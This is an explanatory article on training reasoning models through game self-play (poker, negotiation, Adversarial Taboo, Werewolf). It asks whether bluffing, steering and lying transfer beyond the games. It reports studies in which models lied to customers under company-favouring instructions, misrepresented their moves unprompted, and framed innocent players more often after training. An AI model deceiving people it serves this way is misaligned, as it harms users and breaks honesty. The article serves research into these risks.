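# Game self-play in the training of reasoning models, and whether deceptive tactics transfer with the skills

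## What reasoning training is, and how games entered it

In game self-play, an AI model learns by playing a game against a copy of itself. Programs have mastered backgammon, Go and video games this way. Since 2024, researchers have applied the method to language models, the systems behind chatbots, using poker, word games and negotiation. Their main aim is to improve the models' reasoning rather than their play. They report that models trained on such games also score better on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although the games don't explicitly teach either. Many of these games also reward bluffing, concealment and misdirection, and researchers have looked much less at whether those habits transfer along with the reasoning skills.

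### How a reasoning model is made

Developers first train a language model on billions or trillions of examples of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The result is a *base model*, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style.

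*Post-training* is everything developers do to a model after its initial training to shape what it can do and how it behaves. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. This is called *distillation* when the examples come from a stronger model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying examples. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones.

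In one common form of reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a "reward model", to predict their preferences and score new answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, kept the procedure but replaced the reward model with a program that checks answers. They called this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and others adopted the name. It works wherever a program can check for success, as with a sum that has a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Others had already done this for mathematics alone, and *Tulu 3* extended it to several kinds of task.

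Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) showed in *DeepSeek-R1* how far the method could go with little else. Its researchers took a base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and had the model write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before its final answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the correct layout, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it went back more often to check a step or try another approach. This experimental model also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, so the company added stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to build DeepSeek-R1 itself.

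A *reasoning model* is one that developers have trained to work in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered immediately chose a sugar cube and then argued for it line by line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose coffee beans.

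The reward in this kind of training depends only on the result. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of thought might hold the model back. Training therefore makes any reasoning that leads to a right answer more likely. This matters more in games, where a win by bluffing earns the same reward as a win by calculation.

### Why researchers turned to games

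*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bottleneck in reasoning training: for each new area of reasoning, experts must write the problems, devise the scoring and check the working. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes the need for worked solutions, but someone must still supply each problem and its answer.

One alternative is to let models mark their own work. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) warns that if a model misunderstands a concept, it will mark its mistakes as correct, and further training will entrench them. The paper instead uses a game, whose rules determine the outcome without relying on any model's judgement.

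*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for training on games. The first is that the reward requires neither a human judge nor a model acting as one, because the game engine, the program that runs the game and enforces its rules, computes who won. In the word game that Cheng and colleagues chose, the software mainly has to check one player's messages for one secret word.

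Games also provide unlimited training material, because a model can always play another one, and each game produces new positions to reason about. Liu and colleagues trained a small model for about 25 hours on eight graphics processors without any set of human-written problems. They acknowledge that somebody still has to design the games, and that theirs were simple.

Games are also attractive because the opponent can improve along with the learner. In *self-play*, the same model, or copies of it, takes all sides of a game, so the difficulty rises without anyone setting it. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a model against an unchanging opponent, a small Gemini model from Google. Its win rate climbed from zero to 62.5%, which they took as a sign that it had found weaknesses to exploit. The self-playing model played against a version of itself from 16 updates earlier and won about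 half its games at every stage they measured. Two equally bad players would also split their games, so tests outside the match are needed to show that the model was learning.

Most of the games in this research are *zero-sum*, which means that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In poker, for example, the chips only move between players. Many of the games also have *hidden information*, which one player knows and another does not, such as a card or the lowest price a seller would accept. Tic-tac-toe is zero-sum, but both players can see everything, so they have nothing to conceal. In poker, which has both properties, a player can profit directly from an opponent's false belief.

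### From backgammon to Werewolf

Self-play is much older than language models. Liu and colleagues trace it from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro described in 1995, through the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Cheng and colleagues took their inspiration from AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which improved through self-play without learning from human games. These systems were built solely to win, as was Cicero, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program to negotiate in the board game Diplomacy. The later work uses games for training, and the researchers care mainly about what the model can do outside them.

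In April 2024, Cheng and colleagues at Tencent trained two openly available models on Adversarial Taboo, the first adversarial word game used in this line of work. One player knows a secret word and tries to lure the other into saying it. The models first learned to imitate games played by GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Then, in each of three rounds of self-play, a model played a large batch of games against a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on the winners' turns. The models' scores on reasoning tests rose.

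The drawback of learning from a stored batch is that the model soon differs from the player that produced the games. In June 2025 Liu and colleagues moved to *online* training, in which each update uses fresh games played by the current model. They also replaced the single word game with three games of different kinds: tic-tac-toe, miniature poker, and a simple negotiation. All three last several turns, so a player must plan ahead and respond to the other side's moves.

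Cooperative play entered this training in October 2025, when *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept tic-tac-toe and the miniature poker and added a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score. Hanabi also has hidden information, but a player gains nothing by misleading a partner. It can therefore teach a model to reason about what another player does not know without rewarding it, as poker does, for exploiting that ignorance.

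By autumn 2026 the shortage of games had itself become a research problem, and Li and colleagues used language models to design new ones. One model writes the rules of a game and another turns them into code, inside a fixed framework that controls the reward and the hidden information and that the code cannot alter. A third model, from a different family, programs the same rules independently, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. This procedure yielded 26 new games, and the researchers made 336 variants by altering the rules, size and notation of these and the three original games. Two of the three frameworks, one for betting and one for negotiation, involve hidden information, so adding games can also add opportunities to bluff.

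The other development that autumn was training on *hidden-role games*, such as Werewolf, in which some players must conceal which team they belong to. In October Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded models for reading the other players correctly and for influencing them, and used the win rate as an outside check. A month later He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, based the reward solely on winning or losing, apart from a penalty for moves the game engine could not read. They point out that the earlier self-play studies used two-player games without hidden teams, whereas their own games have four to six players.

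When He and colleagues used self-play in that game, with one model playing both teams, the model improved at first but broke down after about 90 updates, and its messages ran on to the length limit. They got better and steadier results by training a single player alongside frozen teammates, against a stronger, fixed model. This result is a reason to doubt that an ever-improving opponent, which looked like a clear advantage in two-player games, is also an advantage in larger ones.

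### Skill at deceiving and the tendency to deceive

*Transfer* is a change in performance or behaviour on tasks the model was not trained on. The gains that first drew attention to games are transfer of performance, such as a model getting better at algebra after playing poker. A change in honesty would be transfer of behaviour. Researchers looking for such a change have to distinguish *deceptive skill*, which is how well a model deceives when it tries to, from *tendency to deceive*, which is how often it deceives when it could be honest.

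Skill at deception is different from the tendency to deceive. Suppose two clerks handle returns for a shop that would rather keep the money than refund it. The more skilled clerk pays customers what they are owed nearly every time, but on the rare day when she invents a rule about opened packages, everybody believes her. The clerk with the stronger tendency invents rules all day, and customers keep catching him. A shop that wanted honest service would worry about him first, though it might be wise to watch her too.

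Researchers who measure AI systems make the same distinction more generally. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that tests often confuse the two, particularly when the test situations vary in difficulty. For example, a model that tells no lies in a hard negotiation may be honest, or it may have failed to see that lying would help it.

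*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests models on *KnownLieBench*, a set of 112 customer-service cases. The researchers first ask a neutral question to confirm that the model can work out what the customer is owed. The model then serves that customer under private instructions that favor the company's interest and never mention lying. The share of these cases in which the model makes a false claim measures its tendency to lie, and the share of its lies that succeed measures its skill at lying. In most cases, a lie succeeds only if the customer fails to catch it and doesn't receive what they are owed. In a separate condition, the researchers order the model to lie, so that they can distinguish obedience to such an order from lying that arises from incentives alone.

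One of the training experiments on this benchmark suggests that a model can become more skilled at deception without becoming more inclined to deceive. After fine-tuning on examples graded for deception, the model's lies succeeded more often in control conversations, where it had no incentive to lie, but it lied no more often than before in conversations where it had one. Because the two results come from different conditions, they don't cleanly separate skill from tendency.

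Some evidence also suggests that the tendency to deceive rises with skill. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play short games in which players could talk before moving, and did not instruct them to deceive. Every model misrepresented its upcoming move in at least some conditions, and the models that reasoned better tended to do so more. The models differ in many other ways, so this correlation can't show that reasoning training caused the misrepresentation, but it is a reason not to assume that models that reason better are also more honest.

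At the start of this work, Cheng and colleagues reported that self-play improved reasoning, but said it was unclear whether their models had also learned cheating, bluffing or other tricks for winning. They urged developers to check. If self-play improves a model's mathematics, which the games never teach, it might also teach habits of concealment that appear outside the games.

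## The games used and the tactics that win them

A game can teach a model to mislead only if misleading someone helps a player win. The training games differ widely in this respect. A tic-tac-toe player has nothing to hide, but in Werewolf, a player who admits to being a werewolf will probably be eliminated at the next vote.

Players can mislead one another in four ways. A woman selling a car with a worn gearbox, for example, might walk away from an offer she would accept, so that the buyer raises it. This is a *bluff by action*, which misleads without words. She might say nothing about the gearbox (*withholding*), or keep the conversation on the new tyres (*steering*, which directs someone's attention with remarks that may all be true). She might also say that the gearbox is new (*stating a falsehood*). Only the last is strictly a lie, but the buyer may end up equally mistaken in each case.

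### Two games that give no reason to deceive

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to complete a line of three wins. Players typically win with a fork, a mark that threatens two lines at once when the opponent can block only one. An opponent who misses the fork could have foreseen it from the board. None of the four tactics works against a player who looks far enough ahead.

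This makes tic-tac-toe a useful comparison. Both Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues trained some models on it alone, and if those models reason better afterwards, practice at bluffing can't be the cause.

Mini Hanabi has hidden information. The deck has eight cards in two colours, with three 1s and one 2 in each colour. Each of the two players holds three cards facing outwards, so only their partner can see them. Together they try to play a 1 and then a 2 of each colour, and both score a point for every card played correctly. Instead of playing a card, a player can discard one or use a shared token to give a hint, identifying every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card out of order, the pair loses one of three shared lives, and if they lose all three, their score drops to zero.

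The player chooses which hint to give, but the game engine fills in the content, so a hint is always true, though it can still imply more than it states. In one game that Yuan and colleagues describe, a player learned which one of its cards was red and reasoned that its partner probably wanted it to play that card. A hint could exploit inferences like this. Pointing out a red 2 before anyone has played the red 1 might lead the partner to play the 2 too early, but the mistake would hurt both players.

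### Why good poker players bluff

Kuhn Poker is small enough to work out by hand. It uses three cards, ranked from high to low as King, Queen and Jack. Each of the two players puts one chip, the ante, into the pot and receives one card. The third card stays face down.

The first player either passes or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player can fold, which gives up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins. If both players pass, the higher card wins the two antes. If the first passes and the second bets, the first must then fold or call. A player wins or loses two chips if someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

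In a successful bluff, the first player has the Jack, the worst card, and bets. The second player has the Queen, fears that the first has the King, and folds. The first player wins a pot they would have lost if the cards had been compared.

How often such a bluff should happen depends on the second player's decision after a bet. That player should always call with the King, which can't lose, and fold with the Jack, which can't win. A player with the Queen has a real choice, since the bettor must have either the King or the Jack. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, while folding always loses the one-chip ante.

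Let p be the share of the bets facing the Queen that are bluffs with the Jack. Calling then returns 2p − 2(1 − p) chips on average, and folding returns −1. The two choices are equally good when

2p − 2(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 1/4.

A player with the Queen should always fold if fewer than one bet in four is a bluff, and always call if more than one in four is.

An opponent who knew either rule could exploit it. If a player holding the Queen always folds, the first player can win by betting every Jack, and if that player always calls, the first player can stop bluffing and collect an extra chip whenever the King meets the Queen. Play is stable only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, that requires exactly one bet in four to be a bluff.

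If the first player bets the Jack with probability a and the King with probability 3a, one bet in four is a bluff, because the two cards are equally likely. Since 3a cannot exceed 1, a must lie between 0 and 1/3. When a is 1/3, the first player bets every King and one Jack in three. The first player always passes with the Queen, because an opponent with the Jack would fold to a bet and an opponent with the King would call.

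The second player also has to randomize, calling with the Queen one time in three. A first player who bluffs with the Jack then breaks even against the Queen, winning one chip two times in three and losing two chips otherwise. The bluff always loses two chips against the King. Bluffing therefore loses one chip on average, the same as passing, so the first player has no reason to bluff more or less often.

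Because a can be zero, the first player can play perfectly without ever bluffing, as long as they also never open with a bet on the King. The second player must bluff to play perfectly. After a pass, betting the King is always safe and sometimes wins an extra chip, so the second player should do it every time. A first player with the Queen then faces the same choice between calling and folding as before. To make one bet in four a bluff, the second player must bet the Jack one time in three.

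When both players play optimally, the second player gains an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. A second player who never bluffs, but otherwise plays as well as possible, loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to an opponent who exploits this. Bluffing is therefore part of optimal play in this game, and a model that learns to bluff has not malfunctioned or found a loophole in the rules.

The incentive to bluff depends on the opponent, however. Against an opponent who plays a fixed equilibrium strategy, a second player who never bluffs does exactly as well as one who bluffs perfectly, because betting and passing with the Jack return the same amount. Yuan and colleagues tested their models against such an opponent, and also trained one model against the same opponent for comparison. Their test can reveal obvious mistakes, such as folding a King, but not a failure to bluff. In self-play,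 the opponent can learn to fold the Queen against a player who never bluffs, and betting the Jack then earns more than passing with it.

Yuan and colleagues base the reward on the number of chips won or lost, so the calculation applies directly to their training. Liu and colleagues have their players compete over several rounds and reward only the final result. This can change the best frequencies, since a player who is behind may want to take more risks, but opponents can still easily infer what a player holds if that player never bluffs.

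### Bargaining and setting verbal traps

In Simple Negotiation, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. Each player values the resources differently and tries to increase the value of their own holdings through offers and counteroffers.

Suppose Ana values wood at 10 and wheat at 5, while Ben values wood at 5 and wheat at 10. Swapping one of her wheat for one of his wood would benefit them both. But if Ben learns how much Ana wants wood, he can demand three wheat for two wood, and she will still gain by accepting. Ana therefore has a reason to withhold her valuations. She could also bluff by turning down a good offer in the hope of a better one, or lie by claiming that she hardly needs wood.

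Liu and colleagues score the negotiation as a zero-sum game, so a trade that leaves both players better off still earns a reward for only one of them. In a real trade Ana might settle for a fair deal, but here she has to gain more than Ben does, so she has more to lose by being open about what she wants.

Adversarial Taboo, the secret-word game, is played entirely through conversation. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced it and called the player who knows the word the *attacker* and the other the *defender*. The attacker may not say the word. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce one guess, which wins the game if correct. A wrong guess lets the game continue under the original rules, but loses the game in the version Cheng and colleagues used for training. If nobody wins within a set number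 of turns, the game is a draw.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' games, the secret word was "momentum". The attacker first asked what physics brought to mind, and the defender listed gravity, force, energy and motion. The attacker then described a ball moving at constant speed and asked which property kept it going in the same direction. The defender answered "momentum" and lost. The attacker told no lies. It won by withholding its purpose and steering the conversation towards an ordinary question whose natural answer was the secret word.

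Yao and colleagues measured how much such concealment helps a player. They designed the strategies for the question-writing and question-answering programs that played, so the experiment shows what works in the game rather than what a model learns from it. The results were similar with two different question-answering programs as the defender.

At first the attacker asked directly about the secret word, the defender simply answered, and the attacker won over 99% of games. The researchers then had the defender announce a guess whenever it was confident enough, and the attacker's share of wins fell to 40% against one defending program and 44% against the other. Next, the attacker hid its target by asking about things related to the secret word instead of the word itself, which raised its share to 71% against both programs, a gain of roughly 30 percentage points.

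In the last round, the researchers made the defender more careful. It collected clues over several turns and gave its second-best answer instead of its best when the second-best was good enough. The attacker's share of wins fell to between 56% and 59%. Like the attacker, the defender was now concealing something, since concealment by one player in this game gives the other a reason to do the same.

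Lying isn't necessary in Adversarial Taboo, but the rules allow it. In another of Cheng and colleagues' games, the secret word was "vaccine", and the attacker opened by mentioning an article about public health it had recently read. The attacker was a language model and had read no such article, so the pretext was invented. The defender guessed the word and won. Cheng and colleagues train only on the winner's turns, so training would have reinforced the pretext only if the attacker had won.

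### Games with hidden teams

He and colleagues trained models on three hidden-role games. Their version of Werewolf, called Werewolves, has two werewolves, who know each other, and four villagers. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill. One villager, the Seer, learns whether a chosen player is a werewolf, and another, the Witch, has one potion to save the victim and one to poison somebody. Each day every living player speaks once, and the group executes whoever gets the most votes. The villagers win once both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers.

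In one game, the Seer announced that Donald was a villager and said it was suspicious that Kathleen and Laura were pushing for a vote against Shirley. The other villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf.

A werewolf has to speak every day as well. It can withhold what it knows and steer suspicion towards a villager, or it can lie, for instance by claiming to be the Seer. It can also bluff through its actions, such as voting against its partner to look innocent. Villagers may have something to hide too, since a Seer who reveals the role becomes an obvious target that night.

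In Undercover, four Civilians share a secret word and two Undercovers have a related one. Each player sees only their own word. In every round, each player describes their word in one sentence without naming it, and the group then votes someone out. The Civilians win by removing both Undercovers, and the Undercovers win if the game comes down to one player from each side.

Suppose the Civilians have "vacuum cleaner" and the Undercovers have "lawn mower". The first speaker says it is noisy, which is true of both. The second says it is used on carpets. An Undercover who hears this can work out which side they are on and what the other word probably is. They might then say it needs emptying, which is true of many lawn mowers too, or that it picks up dust, which is false of a lawn mower. Civilians also have a reason to be vague, because a precise description helps the Undercovers blend in.

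The third game, Insider, has one Insider, who knows a secret word, and four Citizens, who know only its category. They take turns asking yes-or-no questions, up to 15 in total, which the game answers truthfully. Everyone then guesses the word, and if nobody gets it right, they all lose. If somebody does, each player speaks once about who the Insider might be, and the Citizens win if the Insider gets the most votes.

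The Insider therefore has to help the group without seeming to know the answer. If the word is "penguin", the Insider could steer everyone towards it by asking early on whether the animal is a bird, and then whether it lives somewhere cold. A question can't be false, so this part of the game rewards steering the group without lying. But in the discussion afterwards, an Insider accused of knowing the word will probably have to evade the accusation or deny it.

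He and colleagues kept three other hidden-role games for testing. In Spyfall, a spy must pretend to know a location that everyone else knows. In Resistance, spies join a team and can secretly make its missions fail. In Chameleon, one player must give a convincing clue to a word that only the others know.

The researchers distinguished several forms of deception in what players say. Falsehoods include false claims about one's own role, false statements about the game and *white lies*, such as pretending to agree with someone. Evading a question is a kind of withholding. *Framing*, which means accusing a player one knows to be innocent, is harder to classify. "I inspected her and she is a werewolf" is a falsehood that other players may be able to disprove. "Her vote yesterday seemed odd to me" mostly steers attention, and nothing in the game's record can refute it. A count of outright lies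 would miss much of the second kind of framing, which matters because He and colleagues found that training made framing more common.

### What training reinforces

The table lists the tactics that help win each training game and what the other players receive. The rules of poker and the hidden-role games keep cards and roles secret, so "withholding" refers only to what players choose not to reveal.

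| Game | Tactics that help to win | What other players receive |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | None | Moves |
| Mini Hanabi | None, since misleading a partner costs both players | Moves and true hints |
| Kuhn Poker | Bluff by action | A pass or a bet |
| Simple Negotiation | Withholding, bluff by action, falsehood | Offers and any messages with them |
| Adversarial Taboo | Withholding, steering, sometimes falsehood | Conversation |
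| Werewolves | All four | Speeches and votes |
| Undercover | Withholding, falsehood | One-sentence descriptions and votes |
| Insider | Steering, withholding, falsehood | Questions, a speech and votes |

The last column describes a poker bluff only as a move, which is all the opponent sees. Before it passes or bets, though, the model writes out its private reasoning. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both apply the reward to everything the model writes in its turn, including this reasoning. When a bluff wins, training therefore reinforces the written plan along with the bet.

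Liu and colleagues give an example of such a plan. A player holding the Jack notes that its opponent has won twice with the King, and suggests that betting might exploit the opponent's tendency to call. This is poor reasoning, because a bluff works badly against someone who calls often. If the player won anyway, training would make that kind of reasoning more likely.

In Adversarial Taboo, Cheng and colleagues' models write only the messages that the other player sees, so training reinforces the leading questions but no written plan behind them. This makes the tactic harder to detect than in poker, where a researcher can search the model's reasoning for an intention to mislead. The question about the moving ball looks like something a physics teacher might ask.

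In the hidden-role games, a player can lie outright in plain English. He et al. apply the reward to all the text a player produces, including its speeches, so a werewolf that claims to be the Seer and wins becomes more likely to make that claim again. All of a player's turns in a game receive the same credit, so training reinforces a lie told on the way to a win even if nobody believed it.

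## How a model learns by playing against itself

A model may write several paragraphs of reasoning during a game of Kuhn Poker, but the game engine returns only a single number at the end. Training has to turn that number into small changes to the model. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they divide credit for a result and what they compare that result with.

### One training step

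Liu and colleagues train their models in a loop of 400 updates. For each new game, the system picks tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker or Simple Negotiation at random and sets up an opening position. One model plays both seats, and only the prompt differs. Each prompt identifies the model's player and describes the position as that player sees it, including the moves so far. In poker, the first player's prompt contains that player's card but not the opponent's.

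On its turn, the model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as "bet". A program extracts the action and passes only that to the game engine, which updates the position for the other player's turn.

When the game ends, the engine gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw. Many games run in parallel. Once the system has a batch of 128 samples, it updates the model, and the next games use the new version for both players.

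The update makes everything the winner wrote more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely. To state this precisely, researchers treat the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each situation. The update follows the *policy gradient*:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₚ Σₜ Rₚ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ, p, G) ]

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers and J(θ) for the return a player can expect from them. ∇ is the direction of change in θ that raises the quantity after it fastest. G is the game, p is the seat (0 or 1), and t numbers the turns of the player in that seat. On turn t the player sees the position sₜ and writes the response yₜ, which includes both reasoning and action, and π is the probability the policy gives to that response. Rₚ is that player's return, which in these games is the final +1, 0 or −1. E is an average over many games.

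Because the games are zero-sum, a model playing both sides can't raise its total score. Li and colleagues explain that the update instead treats each side in turn as the learner, with the opponent's moves as part of the game, and adds the two resulting changes together.

Rewarding every move according to the game's final result can reinforce blunders in games the model won and discourage good moves in games it lost. These errors tend to cancel out over thousands of games, because good moves appear in more wins than losses, but they make each update noisy.

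### A separate baseline for each seat

Some of the noise comes from turn order. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first wins more often than an equally good player who moves second, so training on raw wins and losses would often reward a model for having moved first.

Liu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a *baseline*, the return that a seat could expect before the game began. The difference is the *advantage*, and it replaces R in the formula. They call the method *role-conditioned advantage estimation*. For every game and seat, the system keeps a running average b and applies two steps after each result:

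b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

They set α to 0.95, so each new result makes up 5% of the average.

Say the baseline is +0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second, as it would be if the first player won 60% of games and none were draws. A win from the favoured seat then has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a win from the other seat has an advantage of 1.2. The corresponding losses come to −1.2 and −0.8. An upset therefore changes the model half as much again as an expected result. (These figures use the baseline from before the game. Because the algorithm updates b first, it shrinks every advantage by 5%, to 0.76 and 1.14 for the two wins, and leaves their ratio the same.)

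Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing what the model learns on average. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so the model can't make every response more likely at once, and subtracting the same amount from all their rewards has no overall effect.

When Liu and colleagues trained a model without baselines, its reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 200 updates. Some of its responses consisted of the single word "bet" in the required box. They call this *thinking collapse*. The size of the updates first varied erratically and then fell to nearly zero, so the model had also stopped learning. Its mathematics score dropped from 35% to 12%. With baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

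The experiment shows that baselines prevent the collapse, but it's less clear why noise makes a model stop writing out its reasoning. Perhaps a model can drop its reasoning in games this small without playing much worse, and the reward then gives it no reason to start again. A collapse of this kind would also remove the written plans that a researcher might check for an intention to mislead.

### Credit for individual turns

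Liu and colleagues give every turn in a game the same advantage. Yuan and colleagues wanted to assign credit more finely, partly because some of their games give rewards before the end. In Mini Hanabi, for example, a turn can't have helped to earn a point the players already had. Each turn also has rewards and penalties unrelated to strategy: 0.05 for a correctly formatted move, a penalty of 10 for an invalid move, which also ends the game, and an adjustment of up to about half a point in favour of shorter responses.

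Each turn's total is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, and its advantage is that total minus the average total in the batch. If a Hanabi player's four turns earn 1, 0, 1 and 0 points, and we ignore the smaller rewards, the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0. If the batch average is 1, the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1.

Yuan and colleagues started from *group relative policy optimization*, a method that scores several attempts at the same task against one another. Its version for step-by-step rewards adjusts each reward by the batch average and then adds up the results, so the length of a game affects the credit. Suppose two Hanabi games both score 2 points, one after three turns and one after five, in a batch where the average reward per turn is 0.2. Before any rescaling, the shorter game adds up to 2 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 and the longer one to 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. Yuan and colleagues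 avoid this difference by adding up the rewards first and subtracting an average only once.

It has its own drawback. In the Hanabi example, a sensible final hint gets −1 because the average includes early turns, which have more points still ahead of them. Like the luck of the cards, this adds noise but doesn't push the model in a wrong direction on average.

They also calculate the averages separately for each player. This is the same idea as Liu and colleagues' separate baselines, and the two groups developed it at about the same time.

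Yuan and colleagues removed each part in turn to see what it contributed. The results on the training games were mixed. Without turn-level credit, a model trained on Kuhn Poker scored higher from the first seat, at 92 against 79 on a normalised scale. But in Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game kept out of training, its scores fell from above 60 in both seats to about 32. Merging the two players' averages also lowered the Kuhn-trained model's Leduc Hold'em scores, to 36 and 22, but made much less difference to a model trained on Hanabi, where both players share every point. Separate averages therefore seem to matter mainly when one seat has better prospects than the other.

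### Having models write the games

Training on three games requires only six running averages. Li and colleagues' collection has 29 games and 336 variants, so they needed a way to produce many reliable games and a baseline that worked for all of them.

GPT-5 designs the new games and programs them inside the fixed framework. In a betting game, the framework deals the cards and runs the betting, while GPT-5 supplies the rule for ranking hands and the instructions for the players. In Target Sum, one of its games, the hand closest to a target total without going over wins. For a board game, GPT-5 can also define which moves are legal and what they do. In Clampdown, for example, a player captures an opposing stone by trapping it between two of their own.

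Most of the checks rely on replay. The system starts two copies of a game from the same random seed, so that both deal the same cards, then feeds the same moves into both and compares them. What should happen depends on how the copies differ:

- If only the names of the cards or the labels on the board differ, the results must match.
- If a rule about winning differs, at least one result in 60 replays must differ.
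- If the opponent holds different hidden cards, the first player's view must stay the same until the cards are revealed.

When a game fails, GPT-5 receives the test output and revises the code, with at most five attempts in all. In another check, simple score-maximising bots play each other, and at least a quarter of their games must produce a winner. The researchers added this check after finding a negotiation game in which every possible swap left one side worse off, so bots that played sensibly never traded and every game was a draw.

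These tests can't show that the code matches the written rules, so a second model, Qwen3-32B, programs the rules independently. The two programs must give the same result in 60 replays. GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the collection.

The comparison between the two programs rejected only one game, so the researchers tested whether it was useful by planting 30 faulty versions of the three original games. The tests together caught all 30. In three of these versions, the code named the loser as the winner throughout, which could have trained a model to lose. Only the comparison with the second program caught this fault, because the rewards still added up to zero, illegal moves still brought penalties and every game still ended.

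Two models can still misread a rule in the same way. When the researchers checked ten of the games by hand against their written rules, eight matched exactly. In one of the other two, the way scores were rounded changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases, which is probably too rare to affect training much.

### A baseline for hundreds of variants

A running average for each variant and seat works badly in a collection this large, because the model plays most variants only a few times during training. If a seat's true expected return is 0.5, a baseline that starts at zero with α at 0.95 would reach only about 0.2 after ten games, and the model's play would have changed by then.

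Li and colleagues' solution, *CRAB* (corpus-regularised advantage baseline), combines recent results with a prediction. The system plays each variant it picks five times per update, so it can compare any one game with at least four others from the same seat. The average return from those other games, y, is current but noisy. The prediction, m, comes from a simple linear model fitted to all earlier batches, which adds together a contribution from each rule, each size setting and the seat. It can estimate the return for a variant that has never come up, such as a familiar rule on a larger board. But it lags behind the model's current play, and it misses cases where two rules affect each other. The baseline is a weighted average of the two:

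b = (K′y + κm) / (K′ + κ)

K′ is the number of other games in the comparison, and κ is the number of games that the prediction counts for. The researchers set κ to 4. If K′ = 4, y = 0.5 and m = 0.1, then

b = (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.3.

A win then has an advantage of 0.7 and a loss −1.3. With 16 other games instead of four, the baseline would be 0.42, closer to the recent results.

In theory, the best κ is the variance of a single game's return divided by the mean squared error of the prediction. The researchers estimated this ratio to be between 5 and 8 during training, so κ = 4 was a little low, though their measurements suggest that this did little harm. To measure how far each baseline was from the true expected return, they froze a model partway through training and had it play many more games. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the recent average alone, 0.129 for the prediction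 alone and 0.096 for the combination.

The better baseline also made training steadier. When the researchers instead used Liu and colleagues' running averages on the new games, their main model's reasoning scores were below the starting point for most of the run.

CRAB also subtracts half the estimated value of the player's current position, which in a betting game depends largely on the strength of the player's hand. Continuing the example, a weak hand with a value of −0.6 gives an advantage of 1.0 for a win and −1.0 for a loss, while a strong hand with a value of +0.6 gives 0.4 and −1.6. A win with a weak hand, which may well have involved a bluff, therefore counts two and a half times as much as a win with a strong one. But this doesn't favour bluffing over passing, because the same correction applies whatever the player does with the weak hand.

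### Self-play compared with a fixed opponent

Besides the small Gemini model, Liu and colleagues trained models against two other fixed opponents, a Mistral model and a player that moved at random. The table gives the win rates against Gemini and in self-play, where the opponent was the model as it was 16 updates earlier.

| Updates completed | Wins against fixed Gemini | Wins in self-play |
|---|---|---|
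| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The model's gains on reasoning tests from playing against Gemini levelled off below those from self-play. This is better evidence that it was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses than its rising win rate, which would also rise if the model were getting better at the games.

During the levelling off, the model was still getting plenty of wins and losses to learn from, but it was apparently learning less from them that was useful elsewhere. When a game has no draws and a player wins with probability p, the variance of the return is 4p(1 − p). This variance is highest at a 50% win rate, and at 62.5% it is still 94% of that maximum, so a shortage of informative results doesn't explain the levelling off.

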